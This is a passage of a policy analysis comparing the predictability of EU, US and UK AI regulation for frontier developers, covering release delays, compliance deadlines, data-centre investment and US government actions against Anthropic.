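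The closest reported statement to a complaint about Europe is Anthropic's warning, described in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), that stricter AI rules in the United States and other Western jurisdictions could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. This concern is about strictness, and would remain even if every date and duty were certain. The warning also differs in tone from Anthropic's public support for the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, when it argued that the Code and the AI Act, "if thoughtfully implemented", would help Europe use AI to become more innovative and competitive. Each audience heard the point that suited it, but the two statements are compatible, since a rule can be good for Europe and still help a Chinese rival.

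The coverage is only a rough guide to how much of the filing is about Europe, because journalists choose what to quote and a fight with the Pentagon is more newsworthy than a compliance deadline.

Still, the sums involved would justify ranking the EU below the US government and computing supply as a concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $67 billion, and the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are roughly 400 times as large as that fine. An order to withdraw its models from the EU would hurt much more than a fine, but the Commission treats such an order as a last resort.

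### How the two companies' warnings compare

| | SpaceX (xAI) | Anthropic, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| European rules | AI Act as one example among several; specific about the Irish GDPR inquiry | Stricter Western rules could help rivals elsewhere |
| US government | Major customer; launch and spectrum licences; export controls | Supply-chain designation; lost customers; political backlash |
| Computing supply | Chips bought without long-term contracts; power, water and lawsuits over turbines | Very large purchase commitments |
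| Dates of AI rules | None in its main risk factor on AI regulation | None in the reported passages |
| Unclear content | General warning that laws may change and vary between countries | Not prominent in the reported passages |
| Enforcement | Several investigations already under way | Fear of disproportionate action |

Both companies describe enforcement more concretely than any other part of predictability. The schedule itself explains at least some of their silence about dates more simply than indifference would. The dates of the GPAI rules are public and held as planned, so there was little to warn anybody about. The dates that moved belong to the high-risk rules, which mostly affect these companies' customers.

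OpenAI would make a useful third case, because it serves far more consumers than either company and the Commission has been considering whether to designate ChatGPT under the DSA. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* names Cooley and Wachtell as the law firms working on OpenAI's listing. The article also illustrates that a risk factor can cover any risk, with a mock example in which a company says it cannot guarantee that its products won't cause the collapse of civilisation.

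### Talk and action

*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). SpaceX's prospectus lists the AI Act as a risk alongside space debris, geomagnetic storms and the possibility that asteroid mining never becomes a market. Companies list so many risks in these filings that counting mentions of the "EU AI Act" as evidence of harm would overstate the harm.

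Surveys have the opposite weakness, because firms are not liable for their answers. A firm risks nothing by ticking "regulation", and may hope that lawmakers will read the results. Surveys also easily miss firms that left a market or never entered it.

Companies can also be sincere in their concerns about regulation without acting on them. In the EIB's 2025 survey, firms expected regulation to get worse but mostly kept investing. SpaceX warned investors that AI laws could delay or halt its new systems, and said in the same document that it expected to increase its capital spending substantially.

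## What frontier developers have done: releases and data centres

A company risks little by complaining about EU rules, but it loses customers when it holds a product back. The most complete count of delayed or withheld releases is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% (about 41) reached the EU later than the United States or never came, as did 7% (about 26) in the UK.

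The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases they examined to regulation, though they seem to have counted the EU and the UK separately. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially for models that handle images, sound or video. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, which ends before enforcement began.

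*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the DMA, the AI Act and data protection rules as the reasons companies most often give for late products. GovAI's count supports only data protection rules as a reason for delays to the models themselves.

The count has some weaknesses. It relies on public sources for the causes, so it partly reflects companies' own explanations, and a company has an interest in blaming a law instead of its own unfinished work. It gives a minor research model the same weight as a flagship. Meta, which held back about 26% of its releases in the EU, raises the average considerably. The count also can't include models that companies chose not to build because of the rules.

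Some of the delays were partial. In 2024 Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, but European developers could build on the model from the first day. GovAI found that delays became rarer over time, and that the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU in the first five months of 2026. It suggests this happened because companies got better at compliance and authorities clarified how data protection law applies to these models. Both reasons are plausible, but the number of delays doesn't show how much each contributed.

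| Product | What happened | How long | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | OpenAI blocked users in Italy | 4 weeks | GDPR |
| Meta AI assistant (2024-25) | Meta paused the European launch | 40 weeks | GDPR |
| Llama 3.2 image models (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) | Meta's licences excluded EU developers | No end date | Probably the GDPR |
| New Siri (2026) | Apple left it out of iPhones in the EU | No end date when announced | DMA |
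| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Anthropic switched it off worldwide | Under 3 weeks | US export controls |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | The EU's cybersecurity agency got it later than other partners | 13 weeks | No EU rule |

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It also questioned whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data and objected to the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users and negotiated. The Garante lifted the ban on 11 April in return for a list of changes, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April.

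The GDPR had applied for almost five years by then, so its date was no surprise, but OpenAI could hardly have foreseen that one country would use an emergency order against a chatbot so quickly. OpenAI had no office in the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so the one-stop shop did not apply to it and any of 30 national authorities could act (PPC Land, 2026).

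The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media. A court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024. The court held that the power to decide the case moved to Ireland at that point, nine months before the fine.

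The Garante had argued that the one-stop shop covers only continuing violations, not past ones. The court replied that judges would then have to examine the violation before they knew which authority could investigate it. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities. A careful lawyer could therefore have predicted who would lose the dispute over jurisdiction. But almost three years after the ban, there was still no ruling on whether OpenAI's training was lawful, which is the question every other developer needs answered.

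The ban removed ChatGPT from a large market within days and got OpenAI to change its product within weeks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its title as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", which is a little too dismissive, even though the fine came to nothing. For a developer planning a launch, an early emergency order matters more than a €15 million fine years later.

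### Meta's assistant and its open models

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish authority that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults in Europe. Silicon Republic reports that training was due to start on 26 June. Meta paused the plan on 14 June because the authority had asked it to delay. It also postponed the launch of its assistant, Meta AI, saying that without local information Europeans would get only "a second-rate experience" (Baker (2024), in *Meta Delays Launching AI Models in Europe Amid Regulator Concern*).

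Meta AI began to appear in the EU on 20 March 2025, 40 weeks after the pause. Training on European posts started on 27 May 2025, 48 weeks later than planned. Meta therefore launched the assistant without the local data it had called essential, which suggests it could have done so in 2024. The authority had asked Meta to delay the training, and Meta chose to hold back the product as well.

Meta may have made that choice because it really thought the product was too weak, or because it feared that a launch would attract a second dispute. It may also have wanted to put pressure on regulators by withholding the product, and it publicly called the outcome a "step backwards for European innovation". By March 2025, ChatGPT and other assistants were well established in Europe, and waiting had probably become worse for Meta than launching an imperfect assistant.

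CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) said the plan violated the GDPR. The DPC's own account is milder. *DPC statement on Meta AI* says that the regulator identified "a number of issues", raised them with Meta and, in September 2024, asked the European board for a common position. The board responded in December with an opinion on legitimate interests, and Meta AI arrived about three months later.

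Arnal, an economist, attributes this problem to how the EU implements the GDPR rather than to the law itself. Britain had broadly the same law and decided much sooner that Meta could go ahead. The case supports his view fairly well. The text of the GDPR did not change between June 2024 and May 2025, but Meta acted once the authorities' interpretation of it became clearer.

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming open multimodal model, which could work with images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there no rights to the image models. The text-only models remained available. The Llama 4 terms of April 2025 repeated the exclusion, which covered the whole family because every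 Llama 4 model can process images.

The exclusion restricts European developers more than consumers. A start-up in Lyon is not allowed to build on Llama 4, but a company in Chicago is, and it can sell the resulting product to people in Lyon. The barrier is legal, not technical, because the weights are easy to copy. The exclusion is still a loss for European companies that wanted to run a model on their own servers, although they could use open models from Mistral or Chinese developers instead.

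Meta's complaint fits the theory of waiting unusually well because it was about unpredictability, not cost. Releasing weights is also the only kind of launch that a developer cannot reverse. But Meta kept releasing text models under the same uncertain law and never said which rule would have to become clearer before it changed the licence, so its complaint is hard to test. A wish to put pressure on the EU would also explain its behaviour. Data protection law is a more likely cause than the AI Act, because Llama 3.2 came out almost a year before the Act's duties for such models began.

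### The missing products of 2026

Apple announced in June 2026 that its new AI version of Siri would not come to iPhones in the EU at first because of the DMA (Mayo, 2026, *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*). Apple is not a frontier developer, but it had agreed in January to base its new models on Google's Gemini, so the decision closed off one of the largest routes by which a frontier model could reach Europeans.

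The DMA's duties for gatekeepers have applied since March 2024. One is to give competitors access to the same phone functions that the gatekeeper's own services use. Apple knew about this duty long before it finished the new Siri, so neither the date nor the general content can have surprised it. More likely, Europeans don't have the new Siri because Apple did not want to open Siri's functions to competitors, or had not agreed with the Commission how far it had to. Apple has also called for the DMA's repeal, and the lack of a popular feature in Europe helps its case.

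Apple had done something similar with its first set of AI features, which reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones 22 weeks later. Part of that wait was probably unrelated to the law, since the update that brought the features to Europe also added French, German, Italian and Spanish.

The US government caused the most sudden loss of access. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier, and from the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company had to switch both models off for everyone. The order did not explain the security concern in detail.

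The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. The interruption lasted 19 days, though Fortune (2026) puts it at two weeks and DW at about three. DW also reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. GovAI concludes that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners. The export controls explain at most three weeks of the delay. Developers increasingly release their most dangerous models only to organisations they choose, and a European agency then has to wait for the developer to give it access, whatever EU law requires of the model.

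### Did developers hurry to beat the August 2025 cut-off?

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 got two more years to comply with the AI Act. If that mattered to developers, we would expect them to have rushed releases into June and July, leaving few for August and September. The release dates below come from Epoch AI's list of models it has scored for capability. They cover the six frontier developers named at the start, and we count models launched together as one release.

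| Date in 2025 | Release | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated version | Google |
| 10 June | o3-pro | OpenAI |
| 10 June | Magistral Small | Mistral |
| 17 June | Gemini 2.5 Flash, updated version | Google |
| 24 June | Grok 3 mini | xAI |
| 9 July | Grok 4 | xAI |
| **2 August** | **Cut-off** | |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic |
| 5 August | gpt-oss, two open models | OpenAI |
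| 7 August | GPT-5 and two smaller versions | OpenAI |
| 19 September | Grok 4 Fast | xAI |
| 25 September | Gemini 2.5 Flash, updated version | Google |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic |

There were six releases in the two months before the cut-off and six in the two months after it. Meta released nothing on the list in either period. Twelve releases are too few for a statistical test. If each was equally likely to fall on either side of the cut-off, nine or more would still fall before it about 7% of the time.

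None of the six companies has a release on the list between 10 July and 1 August, the last weeks in which a new model could qualify, but three releases came in the week after the cut-off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 three days after it, and OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model in more than two years, five days after it. Both models must have been almost finished in July. A company that cared about the extra two years would have tried hard to release a few days earlier.

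On 1 August, just before the deadline, Google gave paying subscribers Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer. Deep Think is not on Epoch AI's list. Gemini 2.5 was already on the market, so Google had little to gain from the timing.

Developers may have expected new versions to count as old models anyway. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European digital policy group Open Future, warned in advance that providers might try to treat them this way. That expectation could explain why Anthropic was calm about Opus 4.1, an update of a model from May. It explains GPT-5 less well, and OpenAI's own documents describe two later models as new, not as modifications of earlier ones.

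A better explanation is that the extra time was of little use. Nobody could enforce the duties in the first year, so legacy status would have helped in practice only from August 2026 to August 2027. By August 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, so a grace period for GPT-5 would have protected an outdated model.

The enforcement date had a much clearer effect, but on paperwork rather than releases. Every new model needs a public summary of its training data, due by the time the model goes on the EU market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began and 14 weeks after the model's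 release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later, 33 weeks after that model's release.

Other companies also published their summaries around then. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that many more providers had done so by 7 August, but about a third of the models that needed a summary still had none. The legal duty had applied for a year, and its text and template had not changed, but providers could now be fined.

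### Where the money has gone

Decisions about data centres are much harder to reverse than decisions about releases. The figures below are the amounts the companies announced, which are often more than they later spend.

| Company | Announced | Place | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Narvik, Norway | 100,000 chips, with the companies Nscale and Aker |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | North-east England | 8,000 chips at first; paused April 2026 |
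| Microsoft | September 2025 | United Kingdom | $30 billion by 2028, about half of it for infrastructure |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | Sines, Portugal | $10 billion |
| Google | October 2025 | Belgium | €5 billion over two years |
| Google | November 2025 | Germany | €5.5 billion by 2029 |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Paris and Munich | New offices |
| Mistral | February 2026 | Borlänge, Sweden | €1.2 billion |

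The four plans inside the EU that have a price total about $24 billion. Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, over 30 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and the table leaves out smaller and older projects, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York in the same month that it announced its two European offices.

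The pattern within Europe suggests that electricity supply and customers' locations explain this better than EU regulation does. The AI Act and the GDPR apply equally in Borlänge and Frankfurt, so they give developers no reason to prefer one over the other. Mistral, a French company, chose central Sweden, where electricity is cheap and mostly free of fossil fuels. OpenAI chose northern Norway, which has plenty of hydropower. Google has plans for Germany and Belgium, where it sells cloud services to companies, many of which want their data nearby.

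Access to the grid probably matters more than the price of electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre that runs all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If each costs €50 more than in Texas, the owner pays about €44 million more a year, which is small compared with the several billion that the building and its chips cost. A wait of seven years or more for a connection, which is normal in Europe's main hubs, is much worse, because the site earns nothing in that time and the developer will build somewhere else.

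Public money has not been large enough to change this. Most large national subsidies need the Commission's approval under EU state aid rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for a few "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing sites with public and private owners. That is about 3% of Anthropic's commitments.

The only clear pause in the table is in the UK, where the AI Act does not apply. OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and Nscale in September 2025, with room to grow from 8,000 chips to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI paused the project 29 weeks later, on 9 April 2026, and said it would proceed when conditions such as "regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. By regulation it mainly meant the unsettled question of whether developers in Britain may train on copyrighted works without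 permission.

High British electricity prices are a believable reason for pausing Stargate UK, but they were also high in September 2025. The copyright dispute is a less convincing reason because it is about training, and OpenAI had presented the site as a place to run its models for British customers who need their data kept in the country. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) points out that the company was cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* also suggests there were wider uncertainties, and notes that the project rested on a memorandum of understanding with the government. OpenAI's need to save money explains the timing best, because that need had changed since September. The British project was also small and easy to stop.

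### Why moving a data centre does not avoid the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on where the model is sold, and the law firm Steptoe stresses that the provider's location makes no difference. A developer that trains a model in Finland and sells it only in Japan therefore has none of these duties.

Lawmakers had good reason not to tie the AI Act's duties to the place of training. Developers could have escaped them by renting servers abroad, and European developers would have faced costs that their competitors did not. Even on copyright, the Act's recitals state that a provider selling in the EU should have a policy to respect EU copyright law wherever it trained the model. Ordinary copyright law mostly depends on where the copying takes place, so a dispute over British copyright could send training abroad, but the AI Act gives developers no such incentive.

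*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may also cover models that developers never release publicly. According to the recitals, a developer that builds its own model into a product sold in the EU has placed the model on the market too. Purely internal use is generally outside the Act, but only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that keeps its best model in-house but uses it to answer European customers' requests through an older product could well have duties for both. A developer can be sure of avoiding the Act only by doing no business in Europe, and none of the large developers has done that.

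Some European rules, such as those on planning permission, water use and energy reporting, depend on where a data centre is built, so a developer that builds in Texas avoids them. These rules are older and less discussed than the AI Act, but they have much more influence on where data centres go.

Where a developer puts its offices has more legal effect than where it puts its servers. By basing itself in Dublin, OpenAI moved its GDPR supervision to Ireland and got rid of the Italian fine. Its training-data summaries also name OpenAI Ireland as the provider. The same move brings little benefit under the AI Act, because the Commission supervises frontier models from Brussels wherever the developer has its office. Anthropic probably opened its Paris and Munich offices to be near customers and engineers, since it said when announcing them that Europe, the Middle East and Africa was its fastest-growing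 region.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU's main attempt to attract more data centres has been late. The Commission planned to propose the Cloud and AI Development Act in March 2026, then in April, and then on 27 May, according to Digital Watch's *EU delays tech sovereignty package with AI and Chips Act 2*. The Council received the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) on 3 June, a week after the last announced date and 9 to 13 weeks after the original March target.

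Officials gave no reason for the second delay. One possible cause is the negative second opinion in the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The board, which checks the quality of the Commission's analysis, let the proposal go ahead only after officials submitted a version on 30 April. It still wanted a clearer account of what it would cost customers to switch cloud providers.

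A few weeks' delay matters little to a project that takes years, but the lack of detail about the proposal was a bigger problem. The proposal was originally due in March, and on 23 March *Delays, uncertainty, and expectations* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that the Commission had given few concrete details. Companies knew that the Commission wanted to ease access to energy, land and water, but not how it would do so or which cloud providers would count as sufficiently European.

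The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the published text aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The text also sets criteria to help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is protected well enough from foreign control. American developers might therefore get permits more easily but find it harder to sell to European governments. Both changes look favourable for Mistral.

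The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) confirms that the proposal now goes through the ordinary legislative procedure. It would apply from about November 2028 at the DMA's pace, and from October 2032 at the GDPR's. A developer that wants computing power in 2028 can't wait for the law. The largest data centres take less than two years to build once the power is available, so a site started now in Sweden or Portugal could be running before the law applies. For a site near Frankfurt or Dublin, it would be sensible to join the grid connection queue now and decide about the building once lawmakers have agreed on the text.

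## Comparison with the United States and the United Kingdom

Unpredictable EU rules are a reason to favour other countries only if their rules are more predictable. In the United States, the laws written specifically for frontier models are state laws. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Applies from | Months to signature | Months from signature to application | Total months |
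|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Feb 2024 | Vetoed Sept 2024 | Never | – | – | – |
| California, SB 53 | 7 Jan 2025 | 29 Sept 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| EU AI Act, GPAI duties only | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | 38 | 14 | 51 |

### California's two attempts

SB 1047 was the stricter of California's two bills. As first written, it would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that each "lacks hazardous capabilities", according to Tech Policy Press. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next January, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the milder law. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new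 model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers.

Counting from the first bill, it took 23 months for a frontier AI law to start applying in California. That is still less than half the AI Act's time, but much closer to the DMA's 29 months.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took its final form in amendments of 5 September 2025, according to the Legislature's own analysis. Governor Newsom signed it 24 days later, and it applied from 1 January 2026, 118 days after the amendments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published its plan on 19 December, 13 days before the law applied, and that no other major developer had yet done so.

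Such short notice would have been unreasonable for the AI Act's high-risk rules, but it was workable for SB 53 because the law requires much less and large developers already had safety policies and published documents about their models. Developers also didn't have to wait for someone else to write a standard or code, since SB 53 requires each developer to write, publish and follow its own framework. The difference in speed between California and the EU is therefore partly due to how much each law requires.

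### New York's amended law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, on condition that lawmakers would amend it. She complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, 14 weeks after signing the original bill.

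According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers cut the act's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. They also redefined a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

Formally, this is a bigger change after adoption than the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, and it came much sooner after signature. But Hochul had announced that changes were coming, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine could tell clients in December 2025 that the law would probably apply from 1 January 2027. Developers therefore had a year's notice of the new date, while companies waiting for the EU's postponement got a political deal 87 days before the old deadline.

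The amendments also brought the law closer to California's, so a developer that complies with SB 53 already meets most of its requirements. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A large, privately held developer must also tell New York who owns 5% or more of it.

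New York's enforcement is harder to predict than its dates. A new state office can add reporting duties by regulation. It got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, when Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, 52 days before developers must be registered. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois's law also starts in 2027.

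### Washington against the states

Federal politicians have tried to get rid of such laws from the start. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court, or Congress has to pass a law.

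In the meantime, developers have to comply with laws that the federal government wants to remove. Companies preparing for the EU's high-risk rules were in a similar position in early 2026, but the American situation is much less of a burden, because a developer that publishes a safety framework and then learns that it didn't have to has lost very little.

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ on what developers would have to do before a launch. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before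 the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

This range is of little use to a developer, and even less so because bills lapse when the congressional term ends. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, whereas EU proposals normally carry over after an election.

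### Orders that took effect within days

The US government has acted much faster under laws it already had. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute.

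Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on X on 27 February that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had heard nothing directly by then, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). The formal notice came on 4 March, and two days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic could see the dispute coming after months of negotiation, but it could hardly have foreseen the penalty, a designation that by its account the government had never publicly applied to an American company. The scope was also unclear at first. Hegseth implied that no one who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that the designation covered only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts,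 and that the wording of the formal letter supported this.

The courts have made the law less clear so far. Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In August, one court ruled for Anthropic, finding unconstitutional retaliation. In September, the other ruled against it under the other statute, passed in 2018. The appeals court's majority held that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without any bad intent.

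CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that on this reading a supplier could be excluded for openly enforcing its own contract terms. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so its objection is expected, but the dissenting judge made much the same point. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until then, a developer with military customers can't be sure which of its usage rules might get it excluded.

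The export controls of June 2026 came with even less warning. On 2 June President Trump signed an order allowing developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government vetting up to a month before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, calls the ban Washington's most significant step yet to restrict advanced AI.

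Anthropic had already tested the public model's safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute in the weeks before launch, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Despite this voluntary testing, it lost its best product on a Friday afternoon. The company believed the order was a response to a reported "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards. It considered the jailbreak minor and had received only verbal evidence of it. This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have known more than they told the company.

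The government lifted the controls 18 days later, with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for its future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if it thinks Anthropic has broken these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic's new duties appear in a letter from the commerce secretary but not in any statute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government's request to hold back GPT-5.6 "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

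An interruption like this can cost a developer as much as a large EU fine. Anthropic's revenue was about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If the two models had brought in a third of that, and no customer had switched to an older Claude model, 19 days without them would have cost about $1.2 billion. The largest fine the company could face under the AI Act is about $2 billion, and the Commission would probably need years to impose it.

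### Britain's missing bill

The UK has promised a law on frontier AI since 2024 but has not introduced one. Labour's election manifesto that year promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech in July 2024, which set out the government's legislative plans, included a vague commitment to such rules but no bill. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would come within a year. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put it off, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June 2025 it reported that they now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next parliamentary session.

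The plan has since changed again. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always control AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants such principles to come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee asked in September for a bill.

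More than 28 months have passed since the King's Speech, about as long as the EU took to take the DMA from proposal to application. Developers now have no date for the British law, whose subject has shifted from frontier models to AI in general, and then to what the G20 can agree on. If ministers wait for the compact, the date will also depend on other governments.

This has probably done frontier developers little harm so far. The original plan was mainly to make existing voluntary commitments binding, and the large developers already let the AI Security Institute test their models. Copyright is the exception. When OpenAI paused its British data centre, it cited regulation, by which it mostly meant the copyright dispute.

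### Long notice or few rules

The EU's dates are clearly more predictable than Washington's. Developers knew from July 2024 when the GPAI duties and their enforcement would start, and neither date moved. The Commission also explained which steps it would take before restricting a model, starting with questions. The closest European equivalent to the June order is Italy's emergency ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which a national authority imposed under the GDPR.

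The content of the EU's rules is harder to predict than that of California's. The Code of Practice was ready only 23 days before the duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) applied, and it is still unclear whether the AI Act covers an accident during internal testing. California's SB 53 was complete when Governor Newsom signed it. If only these two laws mattered, most developers would find SB 53 easier to plan for than the AI Act.

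Defenders of the American approach can also argue that having few rules gives developers a kind of certainty. A developer that needs nobody's permission can launch a model when it is ready. In the theory of waiting, a company delays a decision only if it expects news that could change it, so a developer that expects no new law has no reason to delay on that account. This was broadly true of most American releases up to the spring of 2026.

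But it holds only until something goes wrong. In June, one reported jailbreak seems to have been enough for the government to act under its existing export-control powers, without Congress. The Pentagon used an eight-year-old procurement law. A developer that looks only at AI legislation will therefore underestimate what the US government can do to it at short notice.

It's hard to say how large this risk is for other companies. Both measures affected Anthropic, which was in open conflict with the administration, so a developer on better terms may face less risk. But OpenAI had no such conflict and still delayed GPT-5.6. If the risk depends on a company's relations with the president, it can also change after an election or a social media post.

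European law does not rule out sudden action either. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, and a serious incident in Europe could well lead to emergency orders. A statute does at least give officials options short of switching a model off. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process. A law like the MONITOR Act could therefore make US regulation both stricter and more predictable. If approval took a month, each launch would lose more time than Anthropic lost in June, but the company could plan for the delay.

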